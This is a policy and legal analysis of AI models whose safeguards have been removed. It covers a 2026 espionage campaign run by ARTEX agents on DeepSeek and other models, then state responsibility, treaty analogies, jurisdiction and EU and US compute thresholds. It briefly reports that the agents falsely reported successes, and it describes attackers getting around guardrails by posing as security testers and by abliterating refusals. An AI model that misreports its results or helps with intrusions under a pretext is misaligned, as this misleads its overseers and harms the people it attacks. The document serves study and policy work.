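### The attacks in 14 countries

In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The attacks reached at least 14 countries, and the agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

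Far more organisations were attacked than are known to have been breached. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine, where they installed a program to let themselves back in. It also saw them trying common passwords against at least 12 others.

The group used ARTEX, a free program whose developer said he had built it for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no language model of its own. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, it gives an outside model a set of tools, keeps a shared record of what the agents have found and divides an intrusion into smaller tasks. A person chooses the target and the model decides which commands to run. This setup lets a model do more without any change to its weights.

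People still contributed a good deal. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese when decisions had to be made. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a file from 2022 that contained authentication keys, and the agent quickly worked out how to use them and got into mailboxes.

Help Net Security's account of CrowdStrike's findings does not mention the attackers modifying the DeepSeek model. It calls the campaign's other model, which CrowdStrike could not identify, "a second commercial LLM", and CrowdStrike expects Chinese-linked groups to keep using ARTEX with commercially available models. This wording suggests that the attackers used ordinary commercial models.

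Evidence from other ARTEX attacks is similar. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) names DeepSeek's Flash models as the most common choice among ARTEX users, and attributes this to their capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when the user presents the work as security testing. If claiming to be a security tester is enough, an attacker doesn't need to remove the model's refusals. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes another ARTEX campaign, discovered by Amazon, in which attackers stole the access keys that companies use to pay for AI services and ran their agents on the stolen accounts. Anyone who uses a model through somebody else's account runs it on a provider's computers and cannot edit its weights.

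On the public evidence, Vapor Panda more likely used an unmodified DeepSeek model, but this isn't proven. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the group could have altered a copy and run it privately. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese research company TeamT5 lists the ability to customise DeepSeek's models among the reasons Chinese hackers like them. The campaign is a reason to worry about the models DeepSeek releases and how easily users can get them to help with attacks, but it is poor evidence that people who modify models are to blame.

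### Extra harm compared with closed models and search engines

An attacker who could not get a model with its safeguards removed might use something else, so the harm the model adds is the difference between what the attacker achieves with it and what they would have achieved with the best alternative. Several recent attacks show that a closed model can be such an alternative.

| Attack | Model | Weights | Reported by |
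|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda against more than 200 organisations | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | Open for DeepSeek | Help Net Security |
| Huapi, a hacking group, against a Taiwanese company's email | A Chinese model, probably DeepSeek | Open, if it was DeepSeek | NDTV |
| Slime22, another group, inside a Taiwanese technology company | Anthropic's Claude Code | Closed | NDTV |
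| A seller of hacking software against a Western think tank | OpenAI's ChatGPT | Closed | NDTV |

CrowdStrike found the offensive AI tool ARTEX working with Anthropic's Claude in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. The FBI reports that ARTEX users stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Even if a government had removed every modified model from the internet, that would not have prevented an attack that ran on Claude.

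Open-weight models probably make attacks easier. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, told Bloomberg that hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much stricter and harder to get around. Hackers who run a model on their own computers also have no provider that might notice an attack and suspend their accounts. Nobody has measured how many attacks these advantages account for.

TeamT5 found that state-linked Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. The company could not always identify the model involved. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of new orders, more staff or a tenser political situation. Even if AI caused the whole increase, most of it could have come from unmodified models.

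Cost also matters. TeamT5 had seen no attacks using Kimi K3 by August 2026, although the model is more capable than DeepSeek's. TeamT5 thought hackers found it too expensive to run. This suggests that the largest open-weight models are less useful to criminals than their test scores imply, at least until computing becomes cheaper.

Accounts of how well AI agents perform in real attacks are mixed. Microsoft saw one Chinese-linked group go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours using ARTEX. In a separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the Russian security company Kaspersky found that attackers had broken in by hand, then installed an AI agent that gained control of administrator accounts in three or four days. Kaspersky's researchers considered the speed and ease of the attack new, but the techniques were familiar and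 existing security tools could detect them. Check Point, another security company, found that ARTEX agents could run large-scale attacks for a few hundred dollars, though they still failed at times and reported successes that had not happened.

There is even less evidence on whether a safety-removed model helps people more than a search engine does. A proper test would give comparable groups of people the same difficult task, with one group using only a search engine, another a closed model and a third a safety-removed model, and then compare how they did. Sokhansanj instead counted answers, the *Financial Times* published examples, and OpenAI compared models with other models. Their results show that dangerous answers are available, but not whether those answers would help a would-be poisoner more than ordinary research would.

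No one has shown that modified models greatly increase weapons risk, as people who favour open release can fairly point out. But this lack of evidence gives only limited support to either side. A good test would be difficult and partly unethical to run, and a result from one year may not hold for the next because the models keep improving.

Modified models play a much clearer role in the making of synthetic child sexual abuse images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for this crime. A search engine cannot produce a new image of a particular child, and the companies that run closed image generators can block the request. Modification can add ability as well as remove refusals, because someone can fine-tune a general image model on such images. The offender needs only the altered model and a computer that can run it, not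 a laboratory or access to a protected network.

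## Can a state make a promise that binds private modifiers?

A treaty binds the states that join it, not the private individuals who live in them. A government that wants to make a promise about modifiers therefore has to promise something about its own behaviour, such as passing a law and prosecuting people who break it. International law also permits a government to guarantee that nobody on its territory will ever publish a certain kind of model, but the government would then be responsible every time someone there published one.

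The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on when a state is responsible in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state is responsible if the conduct counts as its own and breaks one of its obligations under international law. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001, but international courts were already relying on them while they were still in draft.

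Breaking a non-binding pledge has only political consequences, but a government can bind itself legally without a treaty. France did so in 1974, when it publicly committed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. That commitment covered the government's own weapons, which nobody else in France could test.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Under international law, private conduct counts as a state's only if there is a particular link between the two. Establishing that link is called attribution. The International Law Commission rejected the alternative of treating everything a country's citizens do as the conduct of their state, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. If a hobbyist, a company under contract to a defence ministry and a military laboratory each remove the safeguards from the same model, whether each removal counts as the state's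 conduct depends on that actor's link to the state.

The laboratory is the easy case because, under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is an act of the state, whether the organ is a ministry, a court, a province or a junior official. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so a government could not excuse itself by showing that it had told the laboratory not to alter the model's refusals. Purely private conduct, such as a government technician altering a model on her own laptop at the weekend, is not an act of the state.

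Article 5 covers people and companies outside the government that exercise public authority under national law, such as a security firm that guards a prison. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. Most AI contractors' work is more like selling tickets. A company that fine-tunes a model for a ministry is supplying a product, and Article 5 would apply only if the law also gave the company some public power and the company used the model to exercise that power.

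The contractor is more likely to come under Article 8, which applies to anyone who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the ministry orders a version of the model that will plan cyberattacks, the alteration is an act of the state. If the company also keeps a copy and sells it to other customers, a court would ask whether the sale was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. A sale for the company's own profit probably went beyond it, in which case the state would not be responsible. Owning shares in the company would not make the state responsible either, unless the state used those shares to bring about the sale.

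### The "effective control" test

The leading authority on how much control a state must have is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986), usually called Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had funded and otherwise supported the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held the United States responsible for that support, but refused to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. To establish that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed the alleged abuses. Heavy subsidies and the contras' dependence on them were not enough.

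A government might pay for the computers a group uses to modify AI models and publicly praise the group's work. Under the Nicaragua test, the government would be responsible for the removal of safeguards from a particular model only if its officials had directed or controlled that project. The funding would still be the government's own act, so a pledge could forbid it.

In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", in the Tadić case. The International Law Commission distinguishes that case because it concerned individual guilt and which rules of war applied, not state responsibility. The choice of test hardly matters for modifiers, because even overall control required a state to help plan and supervise military operations, in addition to providing money and equipment. The published counts of safety-removed models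 contain no evidence that a government plays such a role in making them.

Proof would be another obstacle. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held that a claimant must identify, with reasonable certainty, who acted and how they were associated with the state. An online handle is seldom enough to do this. A security company's description of hackers as "Chinese-linked" also does not establish that China instructed or controlled them.

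### When a state takes over private conduct

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants were not acting for the state at first, but Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities then approved the occupation and decided to continue it. The Court held that the occupation was an act of Iran from then on.

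A state does not usually adopt a privately modified model just by approving of it. A minister can call a hobbyist's uncensored model a triumph of free expression without the state adopting it. The state might well adopt the model if a ministry republished it as its own official release.

| Basis for attribution | Hobbyist | Contractor | Military laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | No | Normally no | Yes, even against orders |
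| Public authority (Article 5) | No | Only when using powers the law gives it | Unnecessary |
| Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | Only if officials directed or controlled the work | Yes, for what the ministry ordered | Unnecessary |
| Later adoption (Article 11) | If the state makes the conduct its own | The same, for work outside the contract | Unnecessary |

Under these rules, a government that has promised only not to build a dangerous model can wait for a hobbyist to make one and then download it. Using the model would be the government's own conduct, but the promise would not forbid it. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by forbidding its members to produce, acquire, keep or use the weapons.

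### The duty to take reasonable care

A state can also be responsible for failing to deal with private conduct. Iran was already in breach before it adopted the embassy seizure as its own, because it had not done enough to protect the building. This is the idea behind due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm that private persons under its jurisdiction might cause.

The classic case is Corfu Channel. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights.

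That judgment depended on what the state knew, and states often don't know about modified models. The Polish police have no particular reason to know that a resident has modified and uploaded a model. They would know if the Japanese government sent them the account name, a link to the file and evidence of what the model could do. A pledge with a procedure for such notices would make ignorance a much weaker excuse.

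The Court went further in the Pulp Mills case of 2010, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on the river they share. It held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules and also be reasonably vigilant in enforcing them against private operators.

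Uruguay lost on procedure because it had authorised the mills without first informing the two countries' joint river commission, and the Court did not accept information from the companies as a substitute. Argentina failed to prove that the mills had caused unlawful pollution. A court can therefore find that a state skipped a required step even when the evidence of harm is poor. This is useful for AI pledges because the harm from any one modified model may be very hard to trace.

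### Promising a result and promising an effort

A promise of result commits a state to an outcome, while a promise of effort commits it to take reasonable measures towards one. Duties to prevent something are usually promises of effort. The International Law Commission describes them as requiring reasonable or necessary measures to prevent an event, but not a guarantee that it will not happen.

Two cases from the European Court of Human Rights suggest when each kind is appropriate. In 1985 the court held that Italy owed a result, namely a fair hearing, to a man sentenced to six years in prison by an Italian court without his knowing about the trial. In 1988 it held that Austria had to take reasonable measures to let lawful demonstrations proceed peacefully, but could not guarantee that they would. A plausible reason for the difference is that a state runs its own courts but does not control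 everyone who might disrupt a march. Modifiers are more like the people at a march than like a state's own courts.

The distinction is less sharp in practice. Even in the Italian case, the court asked what more Italy could have done. A promise of effort can also be hard to keep, because the standard for reasonable effort can be demanding.

The wording also affects when other countries can complain. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. But a Roma Tre University report on due diligence (2025) states that a country can be responsible for insufficient care even if no harm follows. Governments could avoid this uncertainty by promising specific steps. If a state promises to pass a criminal law by a certain date and doesn't, it is in breach on that date, whether or not anyone has misused a model.

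In a footnote, the International Law Commission observes that when a state has a duty to prevent certain information from being published, publication may defeat the whole point of the duty. A promise to keep a set of weights private has the same weakness. Once someone has published them, the state has broken its promise and cannot resume compliance, so a useful pledge would also have to cover what the state does after publication.

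### Does a duty of care for AI already exist?

*Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2021) reports that due diligence is conventionally understood as part of particular obligations, such as those on the environment or human rights. It is not a general duty to prevent all harm, and the articles on state responsibility contain no provision on it. Anyone who claims that a state has a duty of care over modified models therefore needs to identify the obligation that duty comes from.

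*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024), a chapter in a handbook on AI and warfare, starts from the position that international law applies to AI by default. States would then have duties of care over some uses of AI without a new treaty. Human rights law is one possible source of these duties. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that the UN human rights office says states must regulate private actors throughout the AI supply chain, including developers and infrastructure providers. A modifier could reasonably count as a developer. But the office's view does not bind states, and a general duty to regulate leaves open whether states must regulate a hobbyist as strictly as a company.

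*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) goes further, arguing that international law obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. The paper argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, but acknowledges that lawyers still dispute its exact legal content. Even if the paper is right, a duty based on the risk of extinction would not extend easily to most modified models, which write fiction or code.

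In July 2025 the International Court of Justice strengthened the general case for duties of care with an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. According to a blog published by Columbia Law School, the court treated the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm as an obligation to act with due diligence, not to achieve a particular result. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the standard "stringent" and points out that customary law binds states outside the climate treaties, including the United States after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes effect.

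By analogy, a country that refused to join an AI treaty might still owe its neighbours some care over what its residents publish. But the analogy is shaky, because states have been developing rules on cross-border pollution for decades and the Court could draw on many environmental treaties. It has nothing comparable for AI models, so a government that wanted a clear duty would do better to write one down than to wait for a court to recognise it.

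### A promise a government could honestly make

Suppose a government promises that nobody under its jurisdiction will make, keep or share a model that gives people real help in making nerve agents. The promise would be dishonest, or at least reckless. One upload would break it, even if the police had done everything possible, and a file on a disconnected laptop could break it without anybody in government finding out.

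A state could honestly guarantee that its agencies will not build, acquire, fund or use a model that its pledge rules out, and that its contractors will not do so on its behalf. It could also promise to make it a crime, by a certain date, to publish such a model knowing what it can do. This is still a promise of result, but the result depends on the state's own institutions. International law treats the legislature as part of the state, so the government could not blame parliament if the law failed to pass, and a federal government could not blame its provinces. A cautious government would therefore pass the law before making the promise.

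An honest promise about the modifiers themselves would commit the state to effort, ideally in steps that other governments can check. The state might agree to fund a team of investigators, respond to foreign notices within ten days, seek the removal of illegal files and report each year how many cases it pursued.

However, a government could do all of this without much conviction. It could pass the law, answer every notice on the ninth day and never prosecute anyone. Other states would have a legal argument that such a government lacked the vigilance the Court required in Pulp Mills, but they would still need evidence that it was not making a real effort.

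### Treaties that reach people through national law

Weapons treaties already use this method. Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and must back the prohibition with criminal penalties. It must also extend those penalties to its nationals abroad and help other members with legal proceedings. A chemist who makes a nerve agent therefore breaks national law, even though he is not a party to the treaty.

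Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is less detailed. It requires members to take any measures necessary "to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of these weapons on their territory or anywhere else under their jurisdiction or control. It lets each country choose the measures and does not expressly require criminal law.

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, applies to all UN members, whether or not they have joined either treaty. It requires them to adopt and enforce laws against any private person who makes, acquires or uses nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against those who attempt, assist or finance these acts. They must also control related materials through physical security, border checks and export rules. A similar resolution on AI would be the quickest way to reach every country, but any of the Council's five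 permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto it.

National courts may narrowly interpret the laws that implement a state's promise. Carol Anne Bond, an American microbiologist, spread irritant chemicals on the car, letterbox and door handle of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. Federal prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In Bond v. United States (2014) the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover such a local crime. An AI law with equally broad wording might meet similar resistance if prosecutors used it against someone who wanted a model to write violent fiction.

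These rules already apply to some people who use modified models. Someone who makes a nerve agent commits a chemical weapons offence whether or not he used a modified model. The person who modified the model he used might be an accomplice if she knew about his plan and meant to help. If she altered it to help with her novel and had never heard of him, prosecutors would have little basis for a case against her.

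### How far the weapons analogy holds

Controls on chemical weapons depend largely on physical things. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare certain chemicals and factories, and international inspectors can visit to check the declarations. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had built its own chemical plant, whereas someone modifying an AI model needs only an ordinary computer and files that anyone can copy. Biological weapons are a closer parallel because a small sample of a microbe can grow into a large quantity, but growing it still requires laboratory equipment and careful handling.

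The comparison is less one-sided on detection. A keyword search finds much of the modifiers' published work, whereas someone making sarin has strong reasons to hide it. But an alteration that stays on a private computer leaves almost nothing for an inspector to find. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

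There are also far more modifiers than people able to make a nerve agent. Their number alone would not defeat a law, since governments prosecute groups much larger than the thousand or so known modifiers for other offences. Copying is the greater problem, because even if police stopped 99 modifiers out of 100, the remaining one could upload a model for anybody to copy, whereas stopping 99 illicit chemists out of 100 would prevent most nerve agent production.

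Lawful uses are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because the weapons treaties already allow for them. Water companies use chlorine, and hospitals and drug companies work with dangerous microbes. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A country could similarly punish people who modify a model in order to help someone make a weapon.

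With chemicals, the quantity is evidence of the purpose. Someone who kept a tonne of a nerve agent ingredient in a garage would be expected to explain why. But a model altered to write crime fiction may be identical to one altered to help commit crimes, so prosecutors would have to prove the modifier's purpose from messages, payments or the way the modifier advertised the model.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, is in some ways a better precedent because it deals with software. Article 6 requires members to criminalise making or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking, if the maker or distributor intends them to be used for that. The article exempts authorised security testing, and members may opt out of parts of it. A model fine-tuned to break into computers might well qualify as such a program. A general-purpose model modified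 only to remove its refusals probably wouldn't, because hacking is only one of many things it can do.

### Who could prosecute whom

International law distinguishes between a state's right to apply its criminal law to someone and its power to arrest them. In the Lotus case of 1927, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice allowed Turkey to try a French ship's officer after a collision at sea killed Turkish sailors. The court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey was able to try the officer because his ship had docked in Istanbul.

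States usually claim jurisdiction over crimes on their territory and often over crimes by their nationals abroad. Many also claim it over acts elsewhere that cause harm on their territory. Suppose the altered Heron model has passed from Poland through a Brazilian redistributor and an American hub to a user in Indonesia, who has it write malware and uses the malware to shut down a hospital in Japan.

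| Person or company | Strongest claim | Other possible claims | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Indonesia, where he acted | Japan, where the damage occurred | Japan can try him only if he travels or Indonesia hands him over |
| Modifier | Poland, where she altered the model | The United States, if uploading to an American hub is part of the offence; Japan, if she knowingly helped with the attack | The alteration must be a crime, or prosecutors must prove that she knew of the plan |
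| Redistributor | Brazil, where he made and posted his copy | The United States and Japan, on the same grounds | Brazil does not extradite its native-born citizens |
| Hub | The United States, where the company is based | Countries where it offers its service | Proof that it knew what the file was for |
| Original developer | China, where it released Heron | Countries where it offers the model | It did not make the alteration or the attack |

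The user is by far the easiest to prosecute because attacking a hospital's computers is a crime almost everywhere. States often have clear jurisdiction over the people earlier in the chain, but it may be unclear whether those people did anything illegal. If Poland has no law against altering the model, Polish prosecutors can't charge the hobbyist for altering it, even though Poland has jurisdiction.

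Differences between national laws would make cooperation harder. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. If Poland banned safety-removed models and Brazil did not, Poland could prosecute the hobbyist, but it could hardly expect Brazil to hand over the redistributor, and his copy would remain available. The weapons treaties reduce this problem by requiring every member to pass similar laws. For hacking offences, the Budapest Convention also requires members that will not extradite their nationals to refer the case to their own prosecutors if the requesting country asks. Brazil, Poland, Japan and the United States have all joined the convention.

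A state could instead extend its law to more people abroad. A rule like the chemical convention's would stop a Polish citizen from avoiding Polish law by making the alteration in another country. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a study of crimes committed with the help of AI agents, suggests that Britain might consider extending its jurisdiction over such crimes across borders. The study discusses agents, not modifiers, but the same approach could apply to both. It would let British courts hear more cases, but it wouldn't help British police identify an anonymous account or arrest anyone in Jakarta. Universal jurisdiction, which lets any state try crimes such as piracy or genocide wherever they occurred, doesn't currently cover publishing a model.

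Japan might also want to hold a government responsible. Each state answers only for its own conduct, so Japan would have to show that the government had a legal duty and failed to take reasonable steps to meet it. It could not simply blame Poland for the hobbyist or Brazil for the redistributor. Poland might never have heard of the upload, and Indonesia might have had no warning of the attack. Japan's best claim would probably be against a government that had promised to act on notices about dangerous models, received one about this file and ignored it.

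## Do today's AI laws and pledges cover people who modify a model?

Most people who modify AI models have no duties under the main AI laws of the EU, California or China. Those laws apply to developers who use very large amounts of computing power, or to organisations that offer AI services to the public, and a hobbyist who uploads a modified model usually does neither. Britain has passed a criminal law aimed at people who modify models, but it covers only tools for making child sexual abuse images. The voluntary pledges cover only the companies and governments that made them.

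### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, as most large language models can. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act acknowledges that people may fine-tune such a model into a new one, but it does not specify when someone who does this becomes a provider.

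The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the dangers that the most capable models pose to public health, safety or society at large. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of significant change if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

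Developers often do not disclose that figure. If a modifier does not know it and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, is among the most capable.

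A modifier who crosses the threshold would not necessarily have to do anything about safety. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. A modifier must do the same, but only for the changes. Anyone who releases the result under a genuinely free licence does not have to provide the documentation. None of these duties concerns what the model will refuse to do. Only someone who significantly modifies a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and notify the Commission within two weeks.

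The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world who supply the EU market, so a modifier in Brazil could in principle be covered. But the supply has to be part of a commercial activity, which can include giving the model away for free. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, says occasional supplies by hobbyists should not normally count as commercial. The Polish crime writer who altered the hypothetical Heron model would therefore probably fall outside the rules, however much computing power she used. The creator of the Dolphin models, who made an uncensored model on commission for Venice.ai, would find it harder to claim that exemption.

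### A fine-tuning run in numbers

A common approximation gives the computing power needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

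Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion). The Commission's indicative threshold for modifying that model is a third of this, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the length of 750 novels, takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one 50,000th of the threshold.

If one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, does 400 trillion useful operations a second, it would finish this fine-tuning in about 29 hours but would need some 166 years to reach the one-third threshold. Under the same approximation, the modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, a third as many as the original model was trained on.

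The original model used less than 10²⁵ operations, so under the fallback rule, a modifier who had no means of estimating its training compute would face the lower fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²² operations. Oddly, that is more than 60 times stricter than the threshold for a modifier who knew the facts. The fine-tuning would still be about 800 times below the stricter threshold.

Merging and abliteration use even less computing power, so they barely count under a measure based on training compute. The criterion also seems to apply to each modification separately, so ten people could each build on the last person's version and together change the model a great deal without any of them becoming a provider.

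The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It reasons that someone who uses a third of the original compute will have used a lot of new data and changed the model in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. The test is a sensible way to identify companies that have in effect built a new model, but it was never likely to identify people who remove a model's refusals.

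### Could removing safeguards be a significant change anyway?

The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test includes whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk. An edit that uses very little computing power could arguably meet that test. For example, a developer may have trained a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. If a modifier removes those refusals and the model can give competent help, the danger to the public may rise sharply.

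The guidelines can also be used to argue the opposite, that a modifier who removes a model's refusals has not created a new kind of risk. The Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and removing refusals generally adds none. The Commission also says that a developer cannot avoid having its model classed as a systemic risk by pointing to existing or planned safeguards. On that approach, the risk was there from the start and the refusals only reduced it. However, the same passage requires developers to keep assessing and reducing the risk, which would be pointless if safeguards did not affect its size.

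The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports the narrow reading. It says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Freshfields, a law firm, similarly says that a significant change is assumed once a modifier passes that third. A lawyer today would almost certainly tell a hobbyist that a small fine-tune creates no duties under this part of the Act.

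Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is legally binding, though, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says each case needs its own assessment and its approach may change, but the FAQ still gave the one-third rule on 24 April 2026. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, so the most likely test case would be a company that removed the safeguards from a very capable model and sold the result.

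The Commission's present reading leaves a gap because, when an outsider makes a small change to a model, neither the outsider nor the original developer is the provider of the altered version. The original developer must manage risks throughout the model's life, but the Commission counts later development as part of that life only if the developer does it or has someone do it on its behalf. The developer of a model with systemic risk should still consider what outsiders are likely to do when it assesses the original. The Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible because the original developer cannot foresee the effects of their changes, but the developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals.

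Lowering the computing-power threshold would not solve this problem, because a threshold low enough to cover a 100-million-token fine-tune would also cover a hospital that trained a model on its medical notes, along with a large share of the people who fine-tune models for ordinary work. The amount of computing power used does not show whether someone removed a model's safeguards. A rule would have to refer to what the modification did, and someone would have to test the model or prove what the modifier intended.

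A company that modifies a model and builds it into a product, such as a recruitment tool, may be the provider of an AI system under the Act. The Act has separate rules for systems, which apply regardless of how much computing power the modification used. But these rules depend on what the system is for, and they give the authorities little power over someone who only publishes weights.

### California and New York regulate the largest developers

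California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as were used to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the example. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

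The law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the statute defines as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold when training the model. If a company released a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a hobbyist fine-tuned it, the altered model's cumulative total would still be over the threshold, but the hobbyist would have used only a tiny fraction of it and so would not be covered. The cumulative count mainly stops a large developer from avoiding the law by splitting one training programme into several smaller runs.

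The heaviest duties apply to even fewer companies. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a "large" frontier developer to write, follow and publish a framework for managing serious risks. Developers making less than $500 million only have to produce a simpler transparency report, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says these risks include a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

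The Act mentions modification in the context of theft and tampering. A developer's framework must explain how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The developer must also report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights if it results in death or injury. Someone who downloads an open-weight model under a licence that permits changes has the developer's authorisation, so neither provision covers their changes. Few of the Act's provisions apply to weights after the developer publishes them.

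New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered one kind of derived model, those made by distillation, which means training a model on the output of another. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing costs exceeded $5 million. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, which excludes practically every independent modifier.

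Under the same version, harm that someone else caused with a model counted against the developer only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. A developer could have argued that whoever removed the safeguards broke the link between its activities and the harm. The state could have replied that such a consequence was highly probable, because strangers claim to strip the refusals from a new model within 90 minutes of its release. No court will now have to settle this on the original wording, because the governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

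### California's earlier attempt to cover derivatives

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closest of any bill to dealing with derivative models. An early version, described in another California State Assembly committee analysis, would have created a state Frontier Model Division to oversee developers' risk assessments. The final version dropped the division but kept detailed rules for who is responsible after a model is modified.

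The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The term "covered model derivative" applied to unmodified copies of such a model, copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and copies altered after training by methods other than fine-tuning, which would have included abliteration. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor these derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties.

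Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the developer's duties. That compute threshold is 30 per cent of the bill's main one, close to the one-third the EU later chose. For smaller modifications, SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for taking care over the new version, whereas under the EU guidelines generally no one becomes its provider.

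This table compares the 100-million-token fine-tune with each of the thresholds.

| Threshold | Operations | How many times larger than the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| EU fallback, original without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 800 |
| EU one-third rule, for the 70-billion-parameter model | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 50,000 |
| EU fallback, original with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79,000 |
| SB 1047, fine-tuner becomes a developer (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 710,000 |
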